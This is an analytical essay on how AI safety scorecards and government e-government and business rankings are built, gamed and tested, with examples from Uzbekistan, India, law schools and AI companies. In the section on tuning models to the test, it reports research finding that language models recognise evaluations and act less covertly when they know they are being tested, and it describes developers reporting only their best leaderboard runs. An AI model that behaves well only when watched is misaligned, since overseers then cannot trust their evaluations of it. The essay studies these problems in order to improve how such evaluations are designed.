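Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition, scored ten companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses what it pays the people who prepare its data. The best score was 54 and the worst was 12. When Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues repeated the exercise six months later, the average score had risen from 37 to 58. This is fairly good evidence of greater disclosure, because the indicators had not changed.

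The fall to 40 is much harder to interpret. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) introduced new indicators on data acquisition, model use and companies' monitoring of that use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They conclude that the earlier progress "has deteriorated". Stanford University (2025) notes the change of criteria but still says that individual companies have become significantly less transparent, citing Meta's fall from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

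The newcomers can't account for the whole drop. Four of the 13 companies were new, and all four would have had to score zero for the other nine to have averaged 58. The revised criteria might account for much more of it. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could score lower in 2025 because the researchers asked about different things. The two totals are therefore weak evidence that Meta and Mistral became more secretive, though they may well have.

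The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41 and says that the team raised its standards. Using that figure, a journalist could truthfully report that the average had fallen 17 points since 2024 or risen four since 2023, but neither change shows whether transparency improved.

### Keeping editions comparable

A compiler can keep a fixed core of indicators and report the core score separately from the full one. The core shows change over time, while the other indicators can cover new risks and replace indicators that have saturated. In the AI Safety Index, the 31 indicators that have appeared in every edition since July 2025 could serve as the core. But reviewers grade whole domains, so the newer indicators can't be separated out of a grade. The institute would have to ask reviewers for a second grade based only on the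 core, at least in the domains whose indicators have changed.

When a formula changes, the compiler should calculate at least one edition with both the old and new formulas. UN DESA could easily have done this for its human capital index in 2024 by leaving out the literacy score. Telecommunications would have been harder because reliable broadband figures were lacking. Stanford's researchers could publish each company's 2025 result on the indicators that were kept in the revision.

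Expert panels can do something similar. The Future of Life Institute could ask reviewers to grade a few of the previous edition's grading sheets alongside the new ones. If the new panel gave the old evidence lower marks than the previous panel did, readers would know that the panel had become stricter. The institute could also calculate changes in grades using only reviewers who graded the same domain in both editions, which would take no extra work from the panel.

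Bands are better than ranks when many scores are close, but some scores will still fall near a cut-off, as Mauritius shows. A publisher can mark a score as borderline when its range crosses a cut-off, and keep a company in its old band until its score has moved by more than the likely error. If the reviewers disagree as much as in the earlier example, OpenAI would have kept its C+ in July under this rule, and the main news would have been that xAI and DeepSeek fell.

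A profile drops the overall total and shows the results for each domain side by side. The letters for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud match in five of six domains and differ in governance, where Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai an F. This comparison is more useful than knowing that Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead overall.

A publisher that wants to keep a ranking can at least check how easily the order changes. Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, studied what happens when decision-makers can't agree on exact weights and accept a range of them. The wider the range, the more the possible rankings can differ. The publisher could therefore state only the comparisons that hold for all weights in the range.

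An outsider can run such checks before publication. WIPO (2012), the UN's intellectual property agency, and the business school INSEAD invited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to audit their Global Innovation Index. The centre examined an early version in March and suggested adjustments, and the publishers took these into account. It also tested how much the main modelling choices affected the scores and ranks. Auditing a scorecard of nine AI companies would take much less work.

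## Recognising and limiting gaming

A score can also rise because a government or company has prepared for the assessment. This is gaming if what the score is meant to represent doesn't improve. Motive is a poor guide to whether preparation is gaming. A ministry may add a privacy policy only because UN researchers look for one, but if its staff follow the policy, citizens are better off and the ministry deserves the point.

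The table gives an example of each main form of gaming.

| Form of gaming | Government | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the visible feature | A chat button on the portal that connects to nobody | A page for reporting safety flaws that nobody reads |
| Writing the missing document | A national AI strategy with no budget | A safety framework that staff ignore |
| Supplying favourable data | School enrolment counted in the most generous way | Survey answers that leave out failed tests |
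| Tuning to the test | Improving only the websites that assessors visit | Training a model on questions like those in a benchmark |

### Thin evidence from e-government

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a government faking a website feature or a questionnaire answer to raise its UN rank. Critics usually explain how a government could do it. e-Estonia's *UN e-Government Survey*, an article from the centre that promotes Estonia's digital services, calls the 2020 survey a "box-ticking exercise". It argues that a country could get top marks in one category by offering a single badly made service and measuring how few people use it, but it doesn't name a country that did so.

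Academic work on the EU benchmark comes a little closer to evidence of gaming. According to Codagnone, Misuraca and colleagues, in *Institutional isomorphism, policy networks, and the analytical depreciation of measurement indicators*, high scores improved the quality that institutions perceived, but not necessarily the real quality or usefulness of the services. Codagnone and colleagues blame a closed circle of officials and experts who grew more alike, which is different from deliberate deception. Salem found that benchmarking drives progress only if governments follow it with long-term reform. Chasing a rank may therefore achieve little on its own, but that isn't evidence of gaming either.

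There is much better evidence that governments prepare for the rankings.

### Uzbekistan's campaign for a higher rank

In 2020 Uzbekistan set up a Republican Council on International Rankings and Indices. The decree establishing it set performance targets for the rankings the government considered most important and required the heads of the responsible agencies to report quarterly, according to Kun.uz's *Council on international rankings and indices established in Uzbekistan* (2020). Tashkent Times reported that improvement in those rankings would be one of the main criteria for evaluating these officials. The finance ministry also has a deputy minister for international ratings, according to UzDaily's *Measures to improve the position of Uzbekistan in international rankings and indices*.

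The campaign extended to the UN survey in September 2023, when President Shavkat Mirziyoyev of Uzbekistan approved a road map for moving the country from 69th place into the top 30. *Proposals to Develop Digital Government Considered* (President of the Republic of Uzbekistan, 2023) describes 53 measures that foreign experts helped develop. The measures include improvements on 112 indicators for online services. These are probably the UN's questions, in which case the plan covers more than three fifths of the 180 on the 2022 questionnaire. The president also told the digital ministry to prepare a presentation for UN DESA on the country's progress.

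A resolution that month created five working groups, each responsible for some of the survey's indicators. According to UzDaily's *How to improve a country’s rating for e-government implementation* (2023), their first task was to study the most important indicators and how the UN calculates them.

The government's own figures suggest that most of the new services were real, although officials could have met some of the targets with empty features. According to dgov.uz's *About the Portal*, the national services portal grew from 350 services and 6.5 million users in 2020 to 932 services and 17 million users in 2026. Both numbers are a little over two and a half times what they were. If most of the new services had been empty, the number of users would probably have grown more slowly than the number of services. However, a "user" may be no more than a registered account, so a count of completed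 transactions would be better evidence.

The dgov.uz site is a more doubtful case. The government launched it in January 2024, under a resolution on improving the UN ranking, to explain its digital system to citizens and businesses. The site collects the national strategies in one place, which probably helps UN researchers more than people who need a government service.

The working groups' tasks also included introducing "international criteria" for assessing how many people are in education and for how long. These statistics feed into the UN's human capital index. If Uzbekistan had been undercounting, the new criteria would correct a mistake. But if officials picked whichever criteria gave the highest figures, the index would rise without anyone getting more education. The published tasks are compatible with either explanation. In the best-documented case of data manipulation in a country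 ranking, the pressure came from the publisher, when World Bank leaders pressed their own staff over the Doing Business index.

Uzbekistan rose to 63rd in the 2024 survey. In July 2026, *Measures to implement a unified digital platform in public administration considered* (President of the Republic of Uzbekistan, 2026) put it at 55th, but that figure may be provisional because the UN didn't release the 2026 results until four months later. Uzbekistan's preparation for the survey is well documented, but whether it amounted to gaming is uncertain.

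Vietnam is a weaker example. After an earlier UN survey, its information ministry proposed that the prime minister assign ministries and local governments tasks to improve the country's rank, according to OpenGov Asia's *Vietnam explores solutions to better e-government*. The ministry also planned a digital government strategy, and nothing suggests that any of this was for show.

### The UN's checks and its lessons

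UN DESA's experts review the volunteers' assessments for intentional bias, fraud and "the submission of inaccurate information to improve scores", according to the United Nations. The review therefore protects against researchers who favour a country as well as governments that make false claims. The United Nations doesn't say how many cases the experts have found.

Such a review can establish that a feature exists, but may not show whether it works. A chat button that connects to nobody would still score a point unless the researcher typed a question and waited for an answer.

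UN DESA also teaches governments how to score well. Its *Local and National E-Government Toolkits* offers guides on how to "assess and satisfy" each criterion, along with more than 600 examples of good practice. In a practical exercise from UN DESA's *The National E-Government Toolkit*, officials check their national portal's features, identify gaps and plan improvements. The department aims to improve services, especially in poorer countries, and honest governments need this information, but it is equally useful to a government that wants to gain points with as little effort as possible.

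### Why yes-or-no questions are cheap to game

To avoid subjective judgments, UN DESA chose to record only whether a website has a feature, according to its *E-Government Survey* (2009), the report of an expert meeting. But the officials who run the website can then see what earns a point as easily as the researchers can, and the officials can stop once they have done enough to get it.

For example, the UN's separate ranking of cities had 95 yes-or-no indicators in 2024, each worth one point, and a city needed 72 points to reach the top group. A city could earn a point by linking to the national portal, which takes a few minutes, or by putting a complicated permit online, which might take a year. A city with 67 points could therefore pick the five easiest missing features from the list, add them and move up a group. Without the list, it would have to improve far more of its website to be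 confident of gaining five points.

Xinhua reported that in 2026 the top group grew from 42 cities to 68 and six cities shared the highest score. An outsider could not tell from these results alone whether the cities had really improved or had gamed the ranking.

The UN's national questionnaire is a little harder to game because it has a middle score for transactions, but a page that only describes a service still gets half the points.

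Rankings are also easier to game when assessors look in only a few places. In the late 2000s, UN researchers examined each country's main website and the websites of its education, health, labour, social welfare and finance ministries. A government could have prepared for the whole inspection by improving those six websites and neglecting the rest.

The EU benchmark is harder to game. Its mystery shoppers follow a user's journey through a service, according to Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark 2024 Method Paper* (2023), so a government has to make the journey work to score well. But the benchmark also uses automated tools to run set checks on web addresses, and a web team can pass those without helping users much.

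Graded scales limit gaming less than one might expect. A safety framework with one vague sentence on each of SaferAI's 65 criteria would score 10 percent overall, more than Cohere's 8 percent.

### Paperwork and substance in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes 30 recommendations for improving each company's future scores "with relatively modest effort". Two of xAI's are nearly identical, so the table counts them as one and sorts the resulting 29 by the least a company could do to satisfy each. The middle column lists recommendations that a company could meet either on paper or in practice.

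| Company | Publish or change a document | Could be either | Change what the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **All** | **13** | **5** | **11** |

The documents include safety frameworks, whistleblower policies, measurable risk thresholds and restored promises to pause development. The changes in conduct include evaluating models before wide internal use (OpenAI), no longer suppressing dissent (Meta) and building "a substantial safety team" (xAI). The middle column includes Mistral's weak benchmark results, which the company could improve either by making its models safer or by training them on questions similar to those in the benchmarks.

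Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received three identically worded recommendations. They could meet two of these through writing alone, so they have the most to gain from producing documents.

A document can be quick to write and still have value. Keeping a promise to pause development could cost a company billions, and California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A measurable threshold also gives outsiders something to check. Documents are a concern when a company could never be caught violating them.

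Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can refuse to reward a policy that looks hollow, whereas a UN survey researcher who finds a feature has to award the point. The reviewers are less well protected against companies that report only favourable results, because the institute can't verify their claims independently. If a company says it tested a model for dangerous capabilities, a reviewer can't tell whether it ran the test once or ran it ten times and reported the most reassuring result.

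### Tuning models to the test

Developers have privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and published only the best result. This well-known public leaderboard ranks models by which of two anonymous answers users prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of large developers could do this. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

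Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if every version is equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true score, and chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest measured score will be about 20 points too high. A developer that tests only one version gets no such advantage.

This affects the AI Safety Index indirectly, because the institute used Arena's ranking from 11 April 2026 to help choose which companies to grade. It could affect whether a borderline company is included, but would have little effect on its grade.

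A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas government websites are not known to change when UN researchers assess them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Later that year, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models were less likely to act covertly when aware of being tested. Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more in some settings.

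Training may inflate a score without anyone at the company intending it, by teaching the model to behave well in situations that resemble tests. A scorecard that relies on model tests should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and include some tests built from ordinary use.

### How to detect gaming

A ranking's compiler can check whether gains are concentrated on easy indicators. Before the results come in, someone outside the scoring team estimates how much work each indicator takes and divides the list into easy and hard halves. Suppose countries A and B each lacked 30 easy features and 30 hard ones, and each has since added 20. Country B added 11 easy features and 9 hard ones. Country A deserves a closer look because it added 18 easy features and only 2 hard ones.

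Country A may not be gaming the ranking by adding easy features first, because sensible reformers do the same. The compiler should compare it with countries that started from a similar score, then check whether it has moved on to harder features by the next edition. UN DESA could already do this, since it holds the answers to every question.

The timing of a company's changes is another clue to gaming. The AI Safety Index's latest cycle lasted about 26 weeks, with about six weeks between the survey and the evidence deadline. If a company's changes were spread evenly over the cycle, about 23 percent of them would fall in those six weeks. For a company that made ten changes to its safety pages, the probability of at least eight falling in that window by chance would be about one in 4,400. Archived copies of the pages would supply the dates, and checking the pages again some months later would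 show whether the changes lasted.

But companies also publish to meet other deadlines. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that five of them published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Publications also cluster around product launches. Timing is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove gaming. It can also be evidence against gaming. Uzbekistan planned to reach 700 online services by the end of 2024, after that year's UN survey had come out, which suggests that its government was not interested only in its next rank.

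The strongest check compares results on published test items with results on similar items the compiler has withheld. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems by writing a new set of similar difficulty and keeping it private. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The most capable models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

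The same comparison could work for websites. If a portal has 80 of 100 published features but only 24 of 40 withheld ones, its pass rates are 80 and 60 percent. The standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.087$$

The gap of 0.20 is 2.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The withheld features may be harder, so the compiler should also check whether other countries show the same gap. With ten withheld features, the standard error would be 0.16 and the result would mean very little. A scorecard with 37 indicators has too few for this method unless each indicator contains many smaller questions, as a model benchmark does.

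### Withheld items and open methods

Keeping a scorecard's questions secret stops companies from preparing narrowly for them, but it also means that companies can't contest the questions and readers can't tell whether the compiler chose ones that favour somebody. Secrecy would defeat much of the purpose of the UN survey, which is to show governments what to improve. Secret questions also leak, particularly to those with the money and staff to look for them.

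A large public pool of questions avoids some of this. UN DESA could publish 540 questions and draw 180 at random for each edition. A feature added only for its point would then have a one in three chance of counting, so the expected reward for gaming would fall by two thirds without any secrecy. Random selection would also add some noise. The result for a country with 60 percent of the features in the pool would typically shift by about three percentage points, which would be tolerable for sorting countries into broad groups but far too much for deciding whether South Korea or Denmark comes first.

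Model tests need secret questions, because a developer can train on anything public, sometimes by accident. The compiler can still publish the subjects, the scoring rules and a few sample questions, and give the full set to an outside auditor before testing starts. Once the results are out, the compiler can release the questions and write new ones for the next edition. Developers can then object to the questions, though later than they would like. Questions about weapons are an exception, since publishing them could do harm, so developers and readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement of them.

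Secret criteria make no sense for safety frameworks, because a company has to know what its framework should contain. The compiler can publish every criterion and keep secret only which commitments it will check. Tax authorities similarly publish their rules but don't announce their audits in advance. For example, a scorecard could pick two commitments at random from each company's framework and ask for proof, within a fortnight, that the company has kept them. A company that had written its framework only for the grade would have to prepare evidence for every commitment in advance or risk being asked for proof it didn't have.

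## How rankings change what governments and companies do

A low rank matters to a government or company only if it worries about what voters, rivals, investors or its own leaders will make of it. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, call this social pressure. They studied its effects in the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. (The Bank abandoned the index in 2021 over irregularities in the data.)

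### Publicity, rivals, targets and money

When the UN released its 2026 e-government results, national ranks were in the news by the next day. Radio Pakistan published *Pakistan climbs 17 places to rank 119th in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026), and Times of Oman published *Oman advances eight places to rank 33rd in UN e-Government Index 2026* (2026). South Korea's interior ministry itself announced that the country had ranked first, according to EconoTimes. Such publicity rewards a rise in rank as much as quality, since Pakistan's government got a good headline even though 118 countries ranked higher.

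Leaders also compare themselves with particular rivals. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said that no Middle Eastern country should have a better investment climate than his by 2007. Doshi and colleagues tested this rivalry on members of the Indian public. They told all participants that India ranked 130th in Doing Business, but varied the rank they gave for China. People who read that China ranked high thought India's own rank was more important and gave higher priority to improving the business climate.

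Some leaders set a target rank for their officials. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed Doing Business. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a specific rank. Russia, for example, aimed to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

Funding can also depend on a ranking. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used parts of Doing Business to help decide which countries to fund. The link is looser in e-government. Kromidha's *Strategic e-Government Development and the Role of Benchmarking* studied six Balkan countries and found that the UN Development Programme had helped four of them pay for national technology strategies, while another part of the UN ranked the results. The sums were small, about seven US cents per person in Albania. Kromidha found that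 such assistance generally had a positive effect in less developed countries, but six countries are too few to separate its effect from other changes in the region.

### What the Doing Business ranking changed

The World Bank introduced its ranking in stages, which makes the effect hard to isolate. It put the first data online in 2002, added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and ranked every country in 2006. Doshi and colleagues tested whether governments in 134 countries cut red tape faster from 2006 onward. In simplified form, their model was:

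$$\ln y_{it} = a_i + \rho \ln y_{i,t-1} + \beta\,\text{Ranked}_t + \gamma t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is country $i$'s result in year $t$ on one measure of red tape, such as the number of procedures needed to start a company. The country's baseline is $a_i$, $\rho$ measures how much of last year's result carries over, $\gamma$ is the existing trend, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The controls include economic growth and World Bank loans. "Ranked" is 0 before 2006 and 1 afterwards, so a negative $\beta$ means red tape fell further than the trend predicts.

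The number of procedures fell about 2 percent below the trend, and the cost of starting a company fell about 5 percent below it. Because each year's result carries over into the next, shifts of that size would eventually build up to about 9 and 15 percent. But neither drop is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and Doshi and colleagues found no clear break in the other two measures, waiting time and minimum capital. The Bank also ranked every country at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison. Anything else that changed worldwide in 2006 could have caused the same drops.

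By 2015 more than 50 governments, including those of Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 countries with committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Governments that already wanted reform may have been more likely to set up a committee, and nobody recorded when each committee began. But countries with committees also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the rest. General enthusiasm for reform is a weaker explanation for that difference, which suggests that the committees picked the reforms that would raise their rank most.

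The best causal evidence is an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All of them read the same facts about an unnamed emerging economy's growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person. Doshi and colleagues randomly told some participants that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business and others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

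| Comparison | Difference in average rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of 30 versus rank of 130 | +1.13 | 0.001 |
| No rank versus rank of 130 | +0.98 | 0.002 |
| Rank of 30 versus no rank | +0.15 | 0.68 |

A bad rank put investors off, but a good one hardly helped. The gap between no rank and a rank of 130 shrinks to 0.59 after adjusting for the investors' backgrounds, with a p-value of 0.10 (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the rank had no effect), so the size of the penalty is uncertain. Real investors also know far more about a country than the four facts in the experiment, and Doshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that a higher rank brings in more investment.

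A government doesn't need such proof to act if it believes investors care. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, promised to raise India from 130th to 50th and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, his industry department published 46 proposals that closely followed the World Bank's indicators. The government adopted many of them, including a cut in business registration time from 27 days to one. India later rose 30 places and entered the top 100 for the first time. Modi wanted the rank as a signal to investors, but faster registration also helps new shopkeepers who have never heard of the index.

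### How law schools reorganised

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how the ranking of American law schools in the magazine U.S. News & World Report can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a school's score comes from a survey of its reputation among academics and lawyers, who may know little about a distant school except its previous rank. Applicants also use the ranking, so a school that falls slightly can attract fewer strong students and score lower the next time.

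Schools therefore reorganised around what U.S. News counted. They moved scholarship money toward applicants with high admission test scores and sent glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs. Some schools also gamed the figures. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports on a later article by the same sociologists, who interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. They described "a kind of arms race" in spending and said the ranking influenced even trivial decisions.

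Interviews are good evidence of how people use a ranking in their decisions, but they can't show how much would have changed without it. The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect. A law school that falls in the ranking loses applicants, whereas an AI company's customers can choose a model for its price and abilities without looking at a safety grade. Sauder and Espeland also argued, in a 2006 article, that business schools felt less pressure because several publications ranked them and a dean could point to the most flattering result. AI companies can do the same. Meta, for instance, could cite SaferAI's rating, which put it just ahead of Google DeepMind.

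### Countries that aim for a UN rank

The United Arab Emirates took rank targets further than most. UAE Vision 2021's *National Key Performance Indicators* lists 52 indicators, 18 of which had a place in an international ranking as their target. The country aimed to come first in the UN's Online Services Index, where it had been 12th in 2014, and made its telecommunications regulator responsible for meeting that target. In 2016 an official named Mansoori told TradeArabia that the effort to come first was a test of "how worthy we are of belonging to the UAE".

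In the 2020 UN survey, the last before the deadline, the Emirates ranked eighth in online services and 21st overall, according to Dubai Media Office. That was an improvement, but well short of the target. By 2026 the country had risen to fifth overall.

Saudi Arabia did better against its own target. Saudi Vision 2030's *An Ambitious Nation* set a goal of moving the country from 36th place in the UN survey to the top five. The target in the government's later digital strategy is only the top ten, according to Digital Watch. Saudi Arabia reached the top five in 2026, four years early, and came first in online services. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, credited Vision 2030.

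The minister may be right, but Saudi Arabia was already climbing quickly before Vision 2030 existed. It rose from 105th in 2003 to 41st in 2012, according to Arab News' *Top 5 ranking for Saudi e-government by 2030*. It also came first in 2026 on the e-government infrastructure indicator that UN DESA had just added, so the new formula may have helped its rank. To find out what rank targets achieve, a researcher would have to compare countries that set them with similar countries that didn't, as Doshi and colleagues did for reform committees.

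Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, set a target of the top 30 for Doing Business. Its officials also follow the UN survey closely. The government portal eGov.kz announced that the country had risen from 28th to 24th in 2024 and noted that it was ahead of Switzerland and Turkey. *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia and South Caucasus Region in UN E-Government Index*, in The Astana Times, reports that after the previous edition the UN's digital government chief, Vincenzo Aquaro, went to Astana to explain the country's rank and recommend improvements. In 2026 Kazakhstan entered the UN's top rating class for the first time, Xinhua reported.

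A rank is a poor target for officials because it also depends on what other countries do. The EU's goal of providing all key public services online by 2030 doesn't have this problem.

### Governments that rank their own agencies

Some governments have copied the technique to compare their own agencies. Schlæger (2016), in *An empirical study of the role of e-government benchmarking in China*, analysed documents on China's schemes. Earlier research had found that e-government benchmarks mostly covered websites, but the Chinese schemes also covered how agencies were organised and, increasingly, internal work that citizens don't see. The basic schemes became a routine census. Schlæger concludes that they strengthen the central government and communicate the Communist Party's values to a fragmented bureaucracy, while leaving local officials some room to adapt.

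India's government ranked its states on whether they had carried out a 98-point plan for business reform. During an election campaign in Bihar, the finance minister attacked the state's leader because Bihar ranked 21st. The United Arab Emirates scores its federal bodies as part of its effort to lead the world in electronic services, according to its government's *Measuring the digital government indices*.

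These schemes are likely to have more force than an international ranking, because a central government often controls its agencies' budgets and their leaders' careers. They can also be more useful, since the government can ask for internal records that UN researchers never see. But whoever designs such a ranking can use it against opponents. In one edition of an Indian ranking, seven of the top ten states had governments led by Modi's party, which might mean that those states cooperated more or that the scoring favoured them.

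### Imitation and reform

EU governments have agreed on common goals for e-government and compare their progress, but no binding law enforces the goals. Codagnone and colleagues found a likeness among the officials and experts involved, which sociologists call "institutional isomorphism". A benchmark can produce all three causes of isomorphism that Kromidha summarises: outside pressure, shared rules and copying.

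Imitation is useful when a government copies something its citizens need. Rankings may do more harm by discouraging governments from finding out what their services achieve. Codagnone and colleagues argue that the prominence of benchmarks that count what governments offer "has probably indirectly limited" efforts to measure tangible effects. This is uncertain, because nobody can observe the studies that governments would otherwise have paid for. But it is plausible, because a minister who already has a score of 90 percent has little reason to commission research that might show the services save nobody any time.

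The same could happen with AI companies. SaferAI, the EU's code of practice and California's law all call for a safety framework, so the companies' frameworks will probably become more alike. If companies get good grades for good frameworks, they have less reason to pay for research into whether those frameworks prevent harm.

Salem is more positive about benchmarking if long-term reform follows, and the Indian case fits this view. Doshi and colleagues add that a leader who already wants reform can use a poor rank to shame reluctant officials and win public support. The disagreement with Codagnone and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because an official can improve what a benchmark measures without learning whether citizens are better off.

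### What the AI scorecards have changed

Several AI companies have made changes after an edition of the AI Safety Index came out. The table lists the clearest cases, along with other events that could explain the changes.

| Change | When | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| xAI published its final safety framework | August 2025, the month after the July edition | xAI had promised a framework in Seoul, had already published a draft, and had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code |
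| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta began answering the survey | Between July 2025 and July 2026 | California passed a law that covers whistleblowing, the subject of nearly half the questions |
| Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy | Between July 2025 and July 2026 | The same law |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks | By July 2026 | American and European legal deadlines were approaching |

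OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy before any of these changes, but only after journalists revealed that it had made departing employees sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements.

The law explains the frameworks better than the index does. The five companies that published or updated one are all American, and California's law applies to large developers. Z.ai has appeared in all four editions and DeepSeek in three, yet neither has published a framework. If a bad grade were enough to make a company publish one, these two would have had the most reason to do so. Mistral, which must follow EU law, hasn't published one either, but the EU's code requires companies to give their frameworks to the regulator, not the public. Mistral also got its first grade only in July 2026.

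The index deserves more credit for the survey responses, because no law requires companies to answer a non-profit's questions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies' participation "shows that they care" and that the survey was influencing their internal discussions. He is well placed to hear about those discussions, but he also has an interest in saying the survey influences them. The trend is less encouraging than he suggests, because the number of responses hasn't risen since December 2025 and xAI has stopped answering. Answering the survey also doesn't make a company's models safer.

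The harm in the investor experiment came from a bad rank, so companies with an F should have the most to gain from improving. Yet xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all ignored the latest survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for others to adapt and add safeguards to. These companies may believe that their customers agree with them or don't care about the grade, in which case the index gives them little reason to change.

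There is better evidence that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index had an effect. Bommasani and colleagues report that, for the second edition, companies gave them previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The index directly caused these disclosures, since the researchers asked for the information, but disclosure is also the easiest thing for a transparency index to change.

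The Future of Life Institute could measure its own influence with a small experiment. It could draft six recommendations for each company, publish three chosen at random, and check which of the six the company had followed by the next edition. With nine companies, there would be 27 published recommendations and 27 unpublished ones. If companies followed 11 of the published recommendations and 4 of the others, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, which would be reasonable evidence of an effect. The institute would have to withhold some useful advice for half a year, so it should publish anything urgent and leave it out of the experiment.

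### The weakened promises to pause

The most important recent change went in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the four highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels.

Some AI companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping model training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

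The argument for this is serious. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones will build the most powerful systems, and the careful company will have less influence over the industry. But every company can make the same argument. If each will pause only when its competitors do, none has to go first, and the promises may never take effect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe".

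Rankings are supposed to improve safety through competition, but these companies cite competition as a reason to promise less. The index did little to discourage them, since Anthropic's overall score hardly changed and the company still came first. A grade that compares companies at one moment is also a poor way to detect when all the leaders weaken their promises together. The institute could publish a separate list of each company's promises, with their dates and whether the company has kept, changed or withdrawn each one.

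An agreement or law that binds everyone would address the companies' argument better than any grade could. The institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development when needed. David Krueger, another panel member, welcomed recent gestures by chief executives toward a coordinated pause or slowdown, but said the executives still weren't telling people how urgent the risk was.

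### Who could make a grade matter

Legislators could cite poor grades as a reason to regulate, so scorecards might be partly responsible for some of the effects that the table attributes to new laws. To show this, a publisher would need evidence that a grade influenced a bill, such as the bill's sponsor citing it in a hearing, and that the grade came before the decision to legislate.

Buyers, insurers and investors could act sooner. A government department could refuse to buy from a company that has no published safety framework, and an insurer could charge it more. They would do better to use individual indicators than the overall grade, as the Millennium Challenge Corporation did with Doing Business. An insurer worried about stolen model weights, for example, learns very little from an overall grade of C+ that also reflects the company's lobbying and watermarking.

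Researchers could test whether buyers would respond to safety grades before the grades appear in contracts or insurance policies. They could repeat the investor experiment with people who buy AI systems for companies, giving everyone the same facts about a supplier and varying only whether its safety grade is a C+, an F or missing. If the buyers' answers varied as much as the investors' did, about 140 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect half as large as the one found among investors.

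## Testing scores against results

A buyer or insurer who acts on a grade assumes that better grades go with better results. Anyone with a few years of scores can test this assumption. Researchers have tested it several times for e-government, and their findings have depended heavily on the method they used.

### How to run the test

The researcher should choose the result before looking at the data. Someone who tests the scores against 20 unrelated outcomes, from tax collection to hospital waiting times, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5 percent test by luck.

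Wealth is the next problem, since rich countries do well on almost everything. Suppose an e-government score has a correlation of 0.70 with clean government. National income has a correlation of 0.85 with the score and 0.80 with clean government. Among countries with similar incomes, the correlation that remains is:

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.85 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.85^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} \approx 0.06$$

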